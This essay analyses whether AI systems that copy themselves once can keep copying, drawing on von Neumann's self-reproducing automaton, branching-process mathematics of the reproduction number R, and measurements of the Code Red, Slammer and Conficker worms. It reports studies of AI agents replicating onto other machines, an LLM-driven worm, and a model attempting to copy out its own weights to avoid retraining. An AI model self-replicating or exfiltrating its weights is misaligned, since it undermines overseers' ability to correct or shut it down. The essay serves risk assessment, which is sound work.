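# Whether an AI system that can copy itself once can go on copying itself, and what a reproduction number above one means for risk

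## What self-replication and recursive replication are, and the argument from one to the other

Self-replication means that an AI system makes a separate, running copy of itself without human help. Recursive replication, which some papers call chain replication, means that the copies go on to make working copies too, generation after generation. The difference matters for shutting the system down, because a system that copies itself once leaves only two running systems to find. If the copies also copy themselves, and each leaves more than one successor on average, the number of running systems keeps growing.

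The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the 1940s, and computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without human action, later put a crude version into practice. In 2023, AI agents built on the leading models of the day still failed at most of the preparatory tasks for copying themselves. From December 2024 on, groups at Fudan University in Shanghai, at Palisade Research and at the University of Toronto reported AI systems that had set up working copies of themselves, and in some cases copies of copies. Nobody has settled whether copies would keep making copies outside a laboratory, or whether each would make more than one.

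### What a replica needs

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs software around it, and researchers call the combination an AI agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop. The software sends the model a prompt with a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes down the next action to take. The software carries out that action on a computer, adds the result to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the task is over.

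An agent has four parts. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, the scaffold is the surrounding software, and the instructions are the text that sets the goal. The fourth part is a machine to run on, usually one with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. A system can copy the first three parts, but it has to find a machine for the copy to run on. The weights are by far the largest of the parts it can copy. They came to about 119 gigabytes for the largest model made to copy itself in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), while the instructions may be a few sentences.

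After moving the files, the system must also start the programs, since files on a disk do nothing by themselves. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, expected each running system to have two programs, a server that runs the model and an agent program that accepts tasks and queries the server. Their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), divides replication into four steps: gaining access to the new device, transferring the weights and code, starting the model and starting the agent.

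Pan and colleagues also required that the replica not depend on its parent's staying alive. This is most of what makes a replica self-sufficient, which means that it runs its own model on its own machine and needs nothing from its parent or the experimenters. The condition excludes agents built on models that are available only through their developer's servers. Such an agent can copy its scaffold to other machines, but parent and copy both stop when the developer cuts them off. Pan and colleagues therefore worked mainly with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

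A single population can contain both sorts of copy. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm driven by an open-weight model and released it on an isolated network. Copies on machines with a GPU ran their own model, while copies on weaker machines, which could not run one, queried a GPU machine elsewhere in the network. The copies on weaker machines extend the worm's reach, but they cannot reason without the GPU machines.

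### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"AI can replicate itself" may mean any of the following, in rising order of difficulty:

1. The system can do the component steps, such as renting a server or installing a model, when somebody sets each as a separate task.
2. The system can replicate end to end once, carrying out every step in one continuous run without human help.
3. The system's copies can replicate too.
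4. The population of copies grows.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next. For example, a system can do very well on separate tests of the component steps and still fail most whole replications. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones in each of their runs, and a system that passed each of eight such milestones nine times out of ten would finish only 43% of its runs. Tests of component steps also tend to differ in kind from a whole replication. The hardest task in *SOCK*, a self-replication benchmark (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), is to copy the agent's code into a neighbouring container (a sealed-off section of a computer that behaves like a separate machine) and report where it went, but the copy doesn't have to run.

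Most of the published evidence does not show that a copy can go on to copy itself. The SOCK benchmark stops after one copying step, and Raizada and colleagues leave deeper chains as an open problem. Pan and colleagues judged a trial a success when both programs were running on the new device and the agent answered a greeting. That is a sensible check that the copy is running and responsive, but a weak test of whether it can do what its parent just did, which in their experiments took a long series of planned steps and repairs. Air and colleagues were more careful on this point and counted replicas that answer requests separately from replicas that go on to attack the next machine.

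Even if each copy can copy itself, the number of running copies may not grow. If every copy makes exactly one successor and then shuts down, there is still only one running system at the end. Growth requires a reproduction number, R, above one, where R is the average number of working copies that one copy makes before it stops or someone removes it. R depends on defenders and the supply of machines at least as much as on the AI.

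### Von Neumann's automaton

In the 1940s, it was a puzzle how a copy of a machine could itself make copies. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, so it seemed natural that machines could only build machines simpler than themselves, and that any line of descent would eventually end. There also seemed to be an infinite regress. If a machine builds its offspring from a description, and the offspring must have a description too, then the description apparently has to contain a description of itself, which contains another, and so on.

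Von Neumann (1948), in *The general and logical theory of automata*, got round both difficulties with a design in four parts. Automaton A is a constructor that can build any machine from loose components, given an instruction that describes the machine. Automaton B copies an instruction without carrying it out. C is a control mechanism that first makes A build the machine described, then makes B copy the instruction, then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases the machine. The fourth part is the instruction itself. The system reproduces when the instruction describes A, B and C together, because the offspring is then another A, B and C with the same instruction inside.

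The regress disappears because the constructor interprets the instruction tape, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The instruction therefore never has to describe itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use as the fundamental feature of the design. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material in a dividing cell, several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

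The offspring can reproduce only if C inserts the description into it. Without the description, it would have the same constructor, copier and controller as its parent but nothing to build from. The parent can also lose the ability to reproduce. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes a version in which the constructor destroys each description as it uses it, so the system must make and keep an extra copy to reproduce again. A software parent may disable itself. In one failed trial by Pan and colleagues, the AI system shut down the server running its own model because of a suspected conflict between two programs.

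Von Neumann proved that a machine whose copies can also copy themselves is logically possible, but not that it would do well in any particular environment. His automaton floats in a reservoir that holds large numbers of all the components it needs. The design has no provision for fuel, energy or self-maintenance, so, as *From Idea to Reality* points out, any external damage would easily disable it. Von Neumann knew this, and insisted that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without specifying its surroundings.

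### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The AI version of the idea includes much of what von Neumann left out, such as the need to pay for resources that his machine simply took from a reservoir. Since 2023 the usual term has been "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, from Kinniment and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things on its own: make money; turn money or other resources into computing power; install its weights and scaffold on new systems and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy has failed and try another.

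The definition does not require the system to escape its developer's control or steal its own weights. METR left out these steps so that the threshold would still be informative about the risk if someone else leaked or stole the weights.

To measure progress towards autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, twelve tasks that ranged from searching a file system for a password to installing an open-weight model on a rented server and fine-tuning another. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. All twelve were supposed to be easier than ARA, so an agent that fails them is almost certainly not capable of ARA, but an agent that passes them may or may not be. The agents of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023, so the earlier failures are no longer evidence that current agents are incapable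 of ARA.

AI companies added autonomous replication to their safety policies but have since given it less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

### The argument by induction

The argument from one replication to many is that if system A can make a working copy of itself, the copy can do the same because it is also A, and so on without end. Pan and colleagues drew roughly this inference in 2024 when they wrote that a chain of successful replications may finally lead to an AI species outside human control. Their reason, given in 2025, was that a replica with the same functionality as its parent "holds the potential to further self-replicate".

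This has the shape of a mathematical induction, with a base case and a step that leads from each generation to the next. An experiment with one replication supplies the base case. The step needs at least four premises:

1. The copy equals its parent in every respect that matters for copying.
2. It finds an environment equivalent to the one its parent found.
3. It starts with the same goal and the same tools.
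4. Resources remain, above all machines that can run the model.

The argument is worth taking seriously because digital copying is exact. The weights of the hundredth copy can be identical, bit for bit, to those of the first, so the model need not degrade the way a photocopy of a photocopy does. But other things have to match too, and each premise can fail even when the weights are copied perfectly.

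Replication can stop because the instructions get lost. Pan and colleagues told a system to replicate itself and to tell the replica to replicate itself. It did both. Its message to the replica read "Replicate yourself as a new running instance on the local device," which doesn't tell the replica to pass the instruction on. If all goes well, the replica makes a copy, but that copy has no task, so the line ends at the second generation even though the original system followed its orders exactly. In von Neumann's terms, the parent interpreted the instruction without copying it. In the chain that Air and colleagues ran across several machines, by contrast, each agent forwarded the whole original prompt.

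The copy's configuration can be wrong. In some of the failed trials by Pan and colleagues with Meta's Llama model, the system did not account for the fact that a live copy needs a running model, and in some cases it started a dummy server in place of the model. More ordinary failures seem to be common. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B copied its full weights to the new machine in 27 runs, but 11 of those runs did not produce a working model.

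The new machine can be weaker than the parent's. In the 2025 experiments by Pan and colleagues, the parent had seven GPUs and the target had one. A copy with that much less hardware may be able to answer a greeting but be too slow, or have too little memory, to repeat a long task.

The targets can also run out. Guan and colleagues ran their worm on a network of 33 machines. A population that starts with one copy and keeps doubling fills a network of that size after about five doublings, and the last copies then have no successors even though they work properly.

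Laboratory set-ups can hide this kind of failure because the experimenters often guarantee a premise themselves. Air and colleagues made the next target appear under the same name at every step, so that one prompt stayed accurate for every generation. This is a reasonable way to isolate the copying, but it guaranteed the environment premise. Outside the laboratory, every copy would have to find its own next machine, and the researchers think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main bottleneck.

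Occasional failures make long unbranched lines of copies fragile, even when each step is quite reliable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all four premises hold at any given step. If each copy makes one attempt and leaves at most one successor, the line reaches its tenth generation about 35% of the time and its fiftieth about 0.5% of the time. Replication is much more likely to continue if copies can try again after a failure or make several successors, so the average number of successors is a better measure than the length of the longest chain.

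The premises are also stricter than they need to be, at least for a system that can solve problems. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks and fails when its author's assumptions are wrong, but an AI agent can sometimes fix a faulty setup. Pan and colleagues deliberately left some necessary software off the list that came with their system, so the system had to notice what was missing and install it. Several systems still replicated. A copy therefore doesn't have to match its parent, as long as it can fix whatever its parent got wrong. Whether errors get fixed this way or accumulate over many generations is, I think, the least tested part of the argument.

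Copies could even do better than their parents. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. One likely way for AI agents to improve is for a parent to pass on what it has learned, if only as notes on what worked, so that the copy doesn't have to rediscover it. Kinniment and colleagues expected that a large population of copies might write better scaffolds for themselves, fine-tune themselves and possibly train more advanced successors. Inheritance can also do harm. Raizada and colleagues warn that the limited amount of text a model can attend to at once may fill up with clutter, and that its decisions may get worse deeper in the chain of copies. The first generation's success rate could therefore overestimate or underestimate the fifth's, and finding out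 which would require measuring the fifth directly.

### Whether a system can, and whether it would

All of this concerns capability, which is whether a system succeeds if it tries, rather than propensity, which is whether it would try. Most of the experiments provide little evidence about propensity because the researchers instructed the system to replicate. Kinniment and colleagues said explicitly that they were testing their agents' ability, not their inclination.

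The evidence on whether models tend to attempt replication is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. They also cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in the control condition. However, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the measured ability to replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. It looks as though particular situations can prompt attempts, but models at the time of those tests did not make them spontaneously.

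Willingness and ability can't be fully separated in a chain of copies, since every generation needs both. In one of the Palisade experiments, the same Qwen model refused in none of 114 runs against the second machine but in 327 of 421 against the third. Still, whether copies can go on copying is mainly a question of capability, because a person who releases such a system on purpose supplies the motive, and the copies then need only the ability.

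## The reproduction number and why one is the threshold

If all of a system's copies can copy themselves, whether their number grows depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of successors each copy leaves. If R is 2, a hundred copies leave about two hundred successors, and those leave about four hundred. If R is 0.5, a hundred copies leave about fifty, then twenty-five, and before long none. The idea comes from demography and epidemiology, which apply it to mothers and infected people, and most of the mathematics carries over unchanged.

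### Attempts times success

In the simplest case, each copy makes n attempts to copy itself, and each attempt succeeds with the same probability, p. The average number of successes is then

R = n × p

With p = 0.2, a copy that gets four attempts has an R of 0.8 and its line will die out, while a copy that gets ten attempts has an R of 2 and its line can grow. So a success rate of 20% doesn't determine whether a population would grow. Neither does a rate of 90%, since R is only 0.9 if each copy gets a single attempt.

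Most experiments on AI replication measure something like p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The number of attempts depends on how long a copy lasts and how long each attempt takes, and a laboratory test usually fixes both. A copy that survives for a week and needs twelve hours per attempt gets fourteen attempts. R would rise if the model worked faster and fall if defenders acted sooner, even if p stayed the same. If the number of attempts varies from copy to copy, the formula still holds with the average number in place of n, provided that every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before it.

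Crawley and Tanaka (2026) reach the same threshold in *Ecology of AI Agents* by comparing gains and losses over time. In the version of their model without collaboration, every agent makes one attempt per time interval, and a successful attempt adds κ agents on average. The population loses a fraction μ of its members in each interval, so it grows only if the success probability is above μ/κ. Suppose each success adds one agent. If a quarter of the agents disappear in each interval, an agent lasts four intervals on average, as in the earlier case of four attempts. The threshold is then 0.25, so a success probability of 0.2 is too low. If only a tenth disappear, an agent lasts ten intervals on average, as in the case of ten attempts. The threshold drops to 0.1, and 0.2 is more than enough.

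R also depends on what counts as a success. Crawley and Tanaka count a new system as a member of the population only if it can help to add further members. If each copy makes 3.5 running copies on average, but three of them land on machines too weak to make any more, only 0.5 successors per copy can continue the line, so R is 0.5 and the line dies out. An experimenter who counted every running copy in the first generation would get 3.5 and wrongly conclude that the line would grow.

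The "recursive reproduction number" in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) is a different quantity. It describes whether improvements in AI research ability lead to further improvements, and is unrelated to the number of copies.

### From one generation to the next

The standard model of a population like this is the branching process. Its simplest form is named after Francis Galton and Henry William Watson, who in the nineteenth century studied how aristocratic surnames die out. The model assumes that each copy's number of successors follows the same probability distribution, and that the copies don't affect one another.

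Generation 0 is a single copy. It makes R successors on average, and each of those makes R more, so generation 2 has an expected size of R^2. A handout from the University of Warwick derives the general result that generation n has an expected size of R^n, because the expected size of each generation is R times that of the one before. Generation 10 therefore has 1,024 copies on average if R = 2, and about 0.11 if R = 0.8.

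An expected size of 0.11 means that most lines have ended by then. The probability that a generation contains any copies can't be higher than its expected size, because a generation that isn't empty has at least one copy. For R = 0.8, the twentieth generation has an expected size of 0.012, so at most 1.2% of lines get that far. Whenever R is below one, this bound keeps shrinking towards zero, so extinction is certain.

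When R is exactly one, the expected size of a line stays at one, but the line is still certain to die out unless every copy makes exactly one successor. According to *Continuous-Time Branching Chains*, a chapter of an online probability text, a branching process either hits zero or grows without limit. If a line with R = 1 had any chance of growing without limit, its expected size would also grow without limit, but it doesn't. The average holds at one because the few lines that survive to a late generation are large enough to offset those that have ended.

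### The chance of dying out when R is above one

Above the threshold, a line can grow but doesn't have to, since the first few copies may simply be unlucky. Let q be the probability that a line with one copy at the start eventually dies out. The first copy makes k successors with some probability f(k). Each successor starts a line of its own, and all k lines die out with probability q^k. Adding up the possibilities gives

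q = f(0) + f(1)q + f(2)q^2 + f(3)q^3 + …

The value q = 1 always solves this equation, because the probabilities f(k) add up to one. When R is above one, there is also a smaller solution, which is the extinction probability.

Take the copy that gets ten attempts with a 0.2 chance of success each. An attempt can fail, with probability 0.8, or it can succeed and start a line that later dies out, with probability 0.2q. The whole line dies out only if one or the other happens on all ten attempts:

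q = (0.8 + 0.2q)^10

One way to solve this is to put q = 0 into the right-hand side, put the result back in, and repeat. This gives 0.107, 0.140, 0.151 and 0.156, and the values settle at about 0.16. The first value is the chance that the original copy makes no successors, the second is the chance that the line has ended by the second generation, and so on. About two thirds of the total risk of extinction is therefore the risk that the original copy makes no successors. A line that gets past its first few generations is very unlikely to end through bad luck.

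Bad luck matters even less when several copies start independently. With two copies, the probability that both lines die out is 0.16^2, or about 2.6%. With ten, the probability that all the lines die out is 0.16^10, or about one in a hundred million.

When R is just above one, a line still usually dies out. If the success rate in the same example is 0.11 rather than 0.2, R is 1.1, and a single line dies out about 81% of the time. If ten lines start independently, all ten die out about one time in nine. A system that had only just crossed the threshold would probably fail several times before one of its lines survived, so a few failed outbreaks would be weak evidence that R is below one.

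### Copies that appear when R is below one

A subcritical line, one with R below one, can still produce a fair number of copies before it ends. The expected total is the sum of the expected sizes of all the generations:

1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + … = 1/(1 − R)

With R = 0.8, the total is five, including the first copy. It rises steeply near the threshold, to 20 at R = 0.95 and 100 at R = 0.99. The total is also proportional to the number of initial copies, so someone who launched a thousand at R = 0.8 would get about five thousand in all. They would all stop eventually, but they could do damage first.

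Individual lines vary a lot around this average. With four attempts per copy and a success rate of 0.2, about 41% of lines end with the original copy, about 28% reach a third generation, and about one in eight produces ten copies or more. A system with an R below one could therefore copy itself three times in a row, or fill a dozen machines, in a single test. To tell whether R is above one, an experimenter has to count successors for many copies, including the copies that made none.

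### Adding time

R does not measure how fast a population grows. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains that, in an epidemic, the reproduction number describes spread from one generation of cases to the next, and the time between generations links it to the rate of spread. An R of 2 could mean that the population doubles every hour or every year.

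The simplest model with time in it has two constant rates. Each running copy makes new working copies at a rate of b per day, and defenders or accidents remove each copy at a rate of d per day. A copy then lasts 1/d days on average and makes b copies on each of them, so

R = b/d

The population grows at a rate of r = b − d per day, and its doubling time is ln 2/r, or about 0.69/r. R is above one exactly when b is larger than d, which is also when r is positive.

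Suppose each running copy makes new copies at a rate b of 0.3 per day and is lost at a rate d of 0.1 per day. A copy then lasts ten days on average and makes three others, so R is 3. The population grows at a rate of 0.2 per day and doubles about every 3.5 days. Starting from a single copy, an average of about 400 are running after thirty days.

If defenders get better at finding copies and d rises to 0.35 while b stays the same, the average copy lasts just under three days, R falls to about 0.86, and the population shrinks slowly, by about 5% a day. A population of 400 copies would still number about 90 a month later, and the 400 and their descendants would make roughly 2,400 new copies before the last one disappeared.

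For the two-rate model, the extinction probability formula in *Continuous-Time Branching Chains* reduces to d/b, which is 1/R, so when R = 3, a third of lines that start from a single copy die out. If every copy instead made exactly ten attempts with a success rate of 0.3, R would also be 3, but only about 3% of lines would die out. With a constant removal rate, some copies last for weeks but others disappear within hours, before they have made anything, so the first copy is much more likely to leave no successors.

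A doubling time on its own doesn't reveal R. All three populations in this table double every 3.5 days:

| New copies per copy per day (b) | Removals per copy per day (d) | Average life of a copy | R | Chance that a single start dies out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.01 | 100 days | 21 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 days | 3 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 day | 1.2 | 83% |

An observer who saw only the growing number of copies could not tell these cases apart. To stop the growth, the removal rate would have to rise more than twentyfold in the first row, but by just over a fifth in the last.

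Getting from a doubling time to R requires the generation time, the average time from a copy's start to the start of the copies it makes. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, showed that the average alone is not enough, because the answer also depends on how much the intervals vary. Their general formula is

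1/R = the average of e^(−ra) over all generation intervals a

The factor e^(−ra) is there because the parents of today's new copies started some time ago, when a growing population was smaller. The longer ago they started, the smaller the population was, and the more successors each parent must have made to produce today's new copies.

With constant rates, the formula gives R = 1 + r/d, which is 1 + 0.2/0.1 = 3 in the worked example, as before. If every interval has the same length T, it gives R = e^(rT), which Wallinga and Lipsitch proved is the highest possible R for a given growth rate and average interval. The average interval in the worked example is ten days, so if every copy made all its successors exactly ten days after it started, R would have to be about 7.4 to give the same doubling time of 3.5 days. Variation in the intervals speeds up growth because successors that appear early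 soon start making copies of their own, which more than makes up for those that appear late.

Wallinga and Lipsitch applied this to the influenza pandemic of 1918. In 45 American cities, the median growth rate at the start was 0.20 per day, a doubling time of about 3.5 days, as in the worked example. But influenza has a much shorter generation interval than the example, averaging 2.85 days in a study of Japanese households. They estimated that R was between 1.57 and 1.77, depending on the assumed spread of the intervals. This is a little over half the value in the example. Early reports of a spreading AI system would probably give little more than counts of copies, so estimates of R could be off by a similar factor or more until somebody worked out which copy had made which.

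### Failures that all copies share

The branching process assumes that each copy succeeds or fails independently of the others. This is doubtful for AI systems, because copies of the same model with the same scaffold have the same weaknesses. A software update that blocks one copy may well block all of them.

Several starts help much less when failures are shared. In the earlier example of ten attempts with a success rate of 0.2, suppose there is a 30% chance that a common fault makes every attempt by every copy fail. Averaged over both possibilities, R is 1.4, still above one. But ten starts now all fail about 30% of the time, rather than once in a hundred million, and a thousand starts would do no better.

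Conditions can also change from one generation to the next for all copies at once. The ordinary average of R is then the wrong test for growth. According to *One Explicitly Solvable Model For The Galton-Watson Processes In the Random Environment* (2020), such a process is supercritical only if the average logarithm of R is above zero. Suppose R is 3 in good generations and 0.3 in bad ones, and each kind is equally likely. The ordinary average is 1.65, but one good and one bad generation together multiply the population by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so over time it shrinks by about 5% per generation. A single very bad generation, such as one in which a provider shuts down most of the copies' accounts, can cancel several good ones.

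Even this corrected growth rate is not the probability of survival. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* distinguishes the two by comparing a model that allows any positive population size with models that allow only whole numbers. The first model lets a population recover after falling to 0.4, when a real population would already be extinct.

### When a few copies make most of the others

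R is an average, and the number of copies a typical copy makes may be far from it. COVID-19 is a well-studied example. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* fitted a branching process to the numbers of imported and local cases in different countries and found that, at an R of 2 to 3, about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of transmission.

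AI copies could easily be as uneven. One copy might land on a fast machine with several GPUs and many other machines within reach, and the next on a slow machine with none. If R stays at 2 but the copies are as uneven as in the COVID-19 estimate, about 74% of them make no successors, and a single line dies out about 89% of the time, compared with 16% in the earlier case of ten attempts per copy and the same R.

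Uneven offspring numbers therefore make most introductions fail, while the few lines that survive can grow at the rate R implies. They also make R hard to measure. A researcher who watched five randomly chosen copies from such a population would see no successors about 22% of the time, even though R is 2. One who happened to watch a rare prolific copy would greatly overestimate R.

### R at the start and R later

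The model also assumes that targets never run out. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* makes the same assumption in its simulations, which use random mixing and "an effectively infinite susceptible population". The assumption is reasonable for the first few generations but becomes less so as the number of copies grows.

Epidemiologists therefore use two numbers. *Comparisons of statistical distributions for cluster sizes in a developing pandemic* defines R0 as the expected number of new cases from one case when everyone is susceptible, and Rt as the same number once control measures apply. Many epidemiologists also use Rt once some people have become immune. For AI copies, R0 would be the expected number of new copies from one copy when every suitable machine is still free and nobody is defending against this particular system. Rt would be the same number at a later time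 t.

If copies choose their targets at random, and an attempt on a machine that already has a copy is wasted, then

Rt = R0 × the share of suitable machines still free

With an R0 of 2, Rt drops to one when half of the suitable machines have a copy. On the 33-machine network of Guan and colleagues, a single initial copy would reach that point after about four doublings. If defenders remove copies but leave the machines open to new ones, the number of copies can settle at the level where Rt is one. If they also fix each machine they clean, the supply of targets keeps shrinking and the outbreak ends.

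An estimate of R thus depends on when it is made. In a simulated epidemic, *Emerging dynamics from high-resolution spatial numerical epidemics* counted how many others each infected person infected. Early on, these counts clustered tightly around R0. As the epidemic went on, they became more spread out and the most common count fell towards zero. Similarly, an average over a whole test on a small network would underestimate what the system could do on a larger one.

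Rt can also rise, for example if copies learn which methods work or if more machines with suitable hardware come online. Crawley and Tanaka also study the possibility that a larger population is better at making copies because its members work together. In this version of their model, all N agents share one attempt per interval, and the chance of success increases with N because more agents can explore more options. The growth condition is the same as before, with the joint success probability in place of the individual one. A small population can then shrink while a larger one grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

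As a made-up example, suppose that each success adds one agent per existing agent, that a quarter of the agents disappear in each interval, and that a lone agent succeeds with probability 0.2. The threshold for growth is a success probability of 0.25, so we would expect the lone agent's line to die out. If each doubling of the group adds 0.02 to the success probability, five agents are still just below the threshold, but six are above it.

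Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't offer it for precise predictions. Several of its assumptions favour growth. A single joint success adds agents in proportion to the whole population, which makes sense if the group has gained access that all its members can use, but not if it has found one more machine. The basic model also leaves out shortages of computing power and assumes that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, though Crawley and Tanaka suggest relaxing both assumptions. It isn't clear whether real groups of agents would gain enough from working together to outweigh these shortages and the greater risk of detection. If they did, a test with one or two copies could correctly measure an R below one even though a few hundred copies of the same system would have an R above one.

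## Internet worms of 2001 to 2008 as measured cases of spread

Copies of an ordinary computer worm can make further copies, because each one is identical to its parent, with its goal and tools built in, and needs almost no memory or computing power. The parts of the induction argument that concern the copy itself therefore hold. Only the environment limits the spread, because it determines whether each copy finds vulnerable machines and how long it runs before somebody removes it. Researchers measured three large outbreaks closely enough to estimate both roughly.

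### Code Red

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours (Moore, Shannon and Brown, *Code-Red*, 2002). It spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Each copy picked internet addresses at random and tried to infect any machine it found there. At its peak, the worm infected more than 2,000 machines a minute.

An earlier version had appeared a week before and hardly spread, although its copies worked. Its random number generator always started from the same values, so every copy went through the same addresses in the same order. As Moore and colleagues explain, new copies kept returning to machines that were already infected or immune. The version of 19 July was almost the same program with the generator fixed.

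Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the outbreak with the logistic model, a standard model of growth towards a limit. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that already have the worm, and let K be the number of machines that one copy can find and infect per hour while nearly all of them are still free. Then

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

The factor a is there because every infected machine infects others, and the factor (1 − a) because attempts on machines that already have the worm are wasted. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

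a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is the time at which half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Growth is exponential well before T and stops well after it. The model assumes that all copies are equally fast, that they choose targets at random, and that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak. The last assumption is wrong but tolerable for a single day. A K of 1.8 per hour fitted the July data well, so the number of copies at first multiplied by about six every hour.

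The outbreak ended at midnight UTC, when the worm was programmed to stop spreading and switch to a different task. Growth had already slowed because few vulnerable machines were left to infect. Restarting a computer removed the worm but not the flaw it exploited, so many machines were reinfected, some while their owners were installing the patch.

The worm kept running on a few machines with wrong clocks and began spreading widely again on 1 August, when its code allowed it to. It reached about 275,000 machines in a day, but Staniford and colleagues found a K of only 0.7. They inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines between the two outbreaks. Moore and colleagues checked this more directly by probing ten thousand of the machines infected in July every day. The patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day in late July, stood at 32% when the second outbreak began,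 and then rose to 64%. The survey is better evidence about patching than the change in K, because anything else that slowed the copies would also have lowered K.

### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a count of at least 75,000 infected machines and estimates that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, while Code Red was about 4 kilobytes.

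The published growth figures don't quite agree. Moore and colleagues give a doubling time of 8.5 (±1) seconds and an infection rate of 7 (±1) machines per copy per minute, and treat the two as equivalent. At seven a minute, a copy takes about 8.6 seconds to make its first successor, but the successors also make copies, so the population should double in about six seconds. If the doubling time is correct, each copy infected about five machines a minute. Moore and colleagues' doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red has a similar problem, since a K of 1.8 per hour implies 23 minutes.

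Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes, before the worm ran out of targets, because its copies were competing for network capacity. Many sites blocked its traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but didn't limit the spread, which was almost complete before the first filters were in place. The measurements follow the worm's traffic over twelve hours rather than individual infections, so they don't show how long a typical copy lasted.

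### Conficker

Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008, about a month after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used. The Center for Applied Internet Data Analysis (CAIDA) monitors a large block of unused internet addresses, where most of the traffic comes from malicious programs. CAIDA's *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* reports that the number of addresses sending such traffic followed an S-curve on the first day and peaked at 114,911 in one hour. *Hybrid Epidemics* (Zhang, Zhou and Chain, 2015) used data from the same monitor and found 430,135 infected addresses over the whole day.

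The later totals are much less certain. *Calculating the Size of the Downadup Outbreak* (Toni, 2009), from the security company F-Secure, estimated that the worm grew from 2.4 million machines to 8.9 million in four days of January 2009, which would be a doubling time of about two days. The research institute SRI International counted 4.7 million addresses for the first variant but estimated under one million active infections; for the second, it counted 6.7 million addresses and estimated under three million active infections. Addresses are a poor guide to the number of machines because many internet providers regularly give their customers new ones. For example, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses infected with Code Red over two weeks of August 2001, but never more than 143,000 active in the same ten minutes.

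It was also hard to tell when growth had stopped. F-Secure's Sean (2009), in *Where is Downadup?*, thought that infections had peaked in the third week of January 2009. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used almost six years of data from 62 countries and found that infections in the typical country peaked only around the end of 2010. They attribute the peak mainly to the worm running out of vulnerable machines. In the median country, the number of infections then fell by 37% a year, and nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years.

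The Conficker worm kept spreading after its makers abandoned it. In 2009 an industry group took over most of the internet domains the makers used to send it instructions, but the copies already had everything they needed to spread. Infections fell no faster in countries with national clean-up programmes than in countries without them.

### From a growth curve to R

None of these growth curves gives R by itself. The July fit for Code Red gives an early growth rate r of about 1.8 per hour. Since the logistic model leaves out removal, this is really the rate at which copies appeared minus the rate at which they disappeared. Since 1/d is the average life of a copy, the constant-rate formula R = 1 + r/d becomes

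R = 1 + 1.8 × (average life in hours)

Leaving the midnight cut-off aside, here is what different assumptions about removal would mean:

| Assumed average life of a copy | Basis for the assumption | R |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Very fast clean-up | 1.9 |
| 2.6 hours | Estimate by Zhang and colleagues for Conficker's first day | 5.7 |
| 24 hours | One restart a day | 44 |
| 67 days | Owners patch 1.5% of machines a day and never restart them | about 2,900 |

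All four rows fit the same growth curve. It shows that R was above one, but almost nothing about how far above.

Researchers did estimate how quickly Conficker infections were removed, but their estimates differ widely. Zhang and colleagues put the average infection at 156 minutes. With their other fitted values, each infected address at first causes about 0.145 new infections and has a 6.4% chance of recovering in every ten minutes, which gives an R of about 2.3 and a doubling time of about an hour and a half. By contrast, a 37% yearly decline in infections implies an average life of about two years if there are no new infections, and the same early growth would then require an R of about 9,000.

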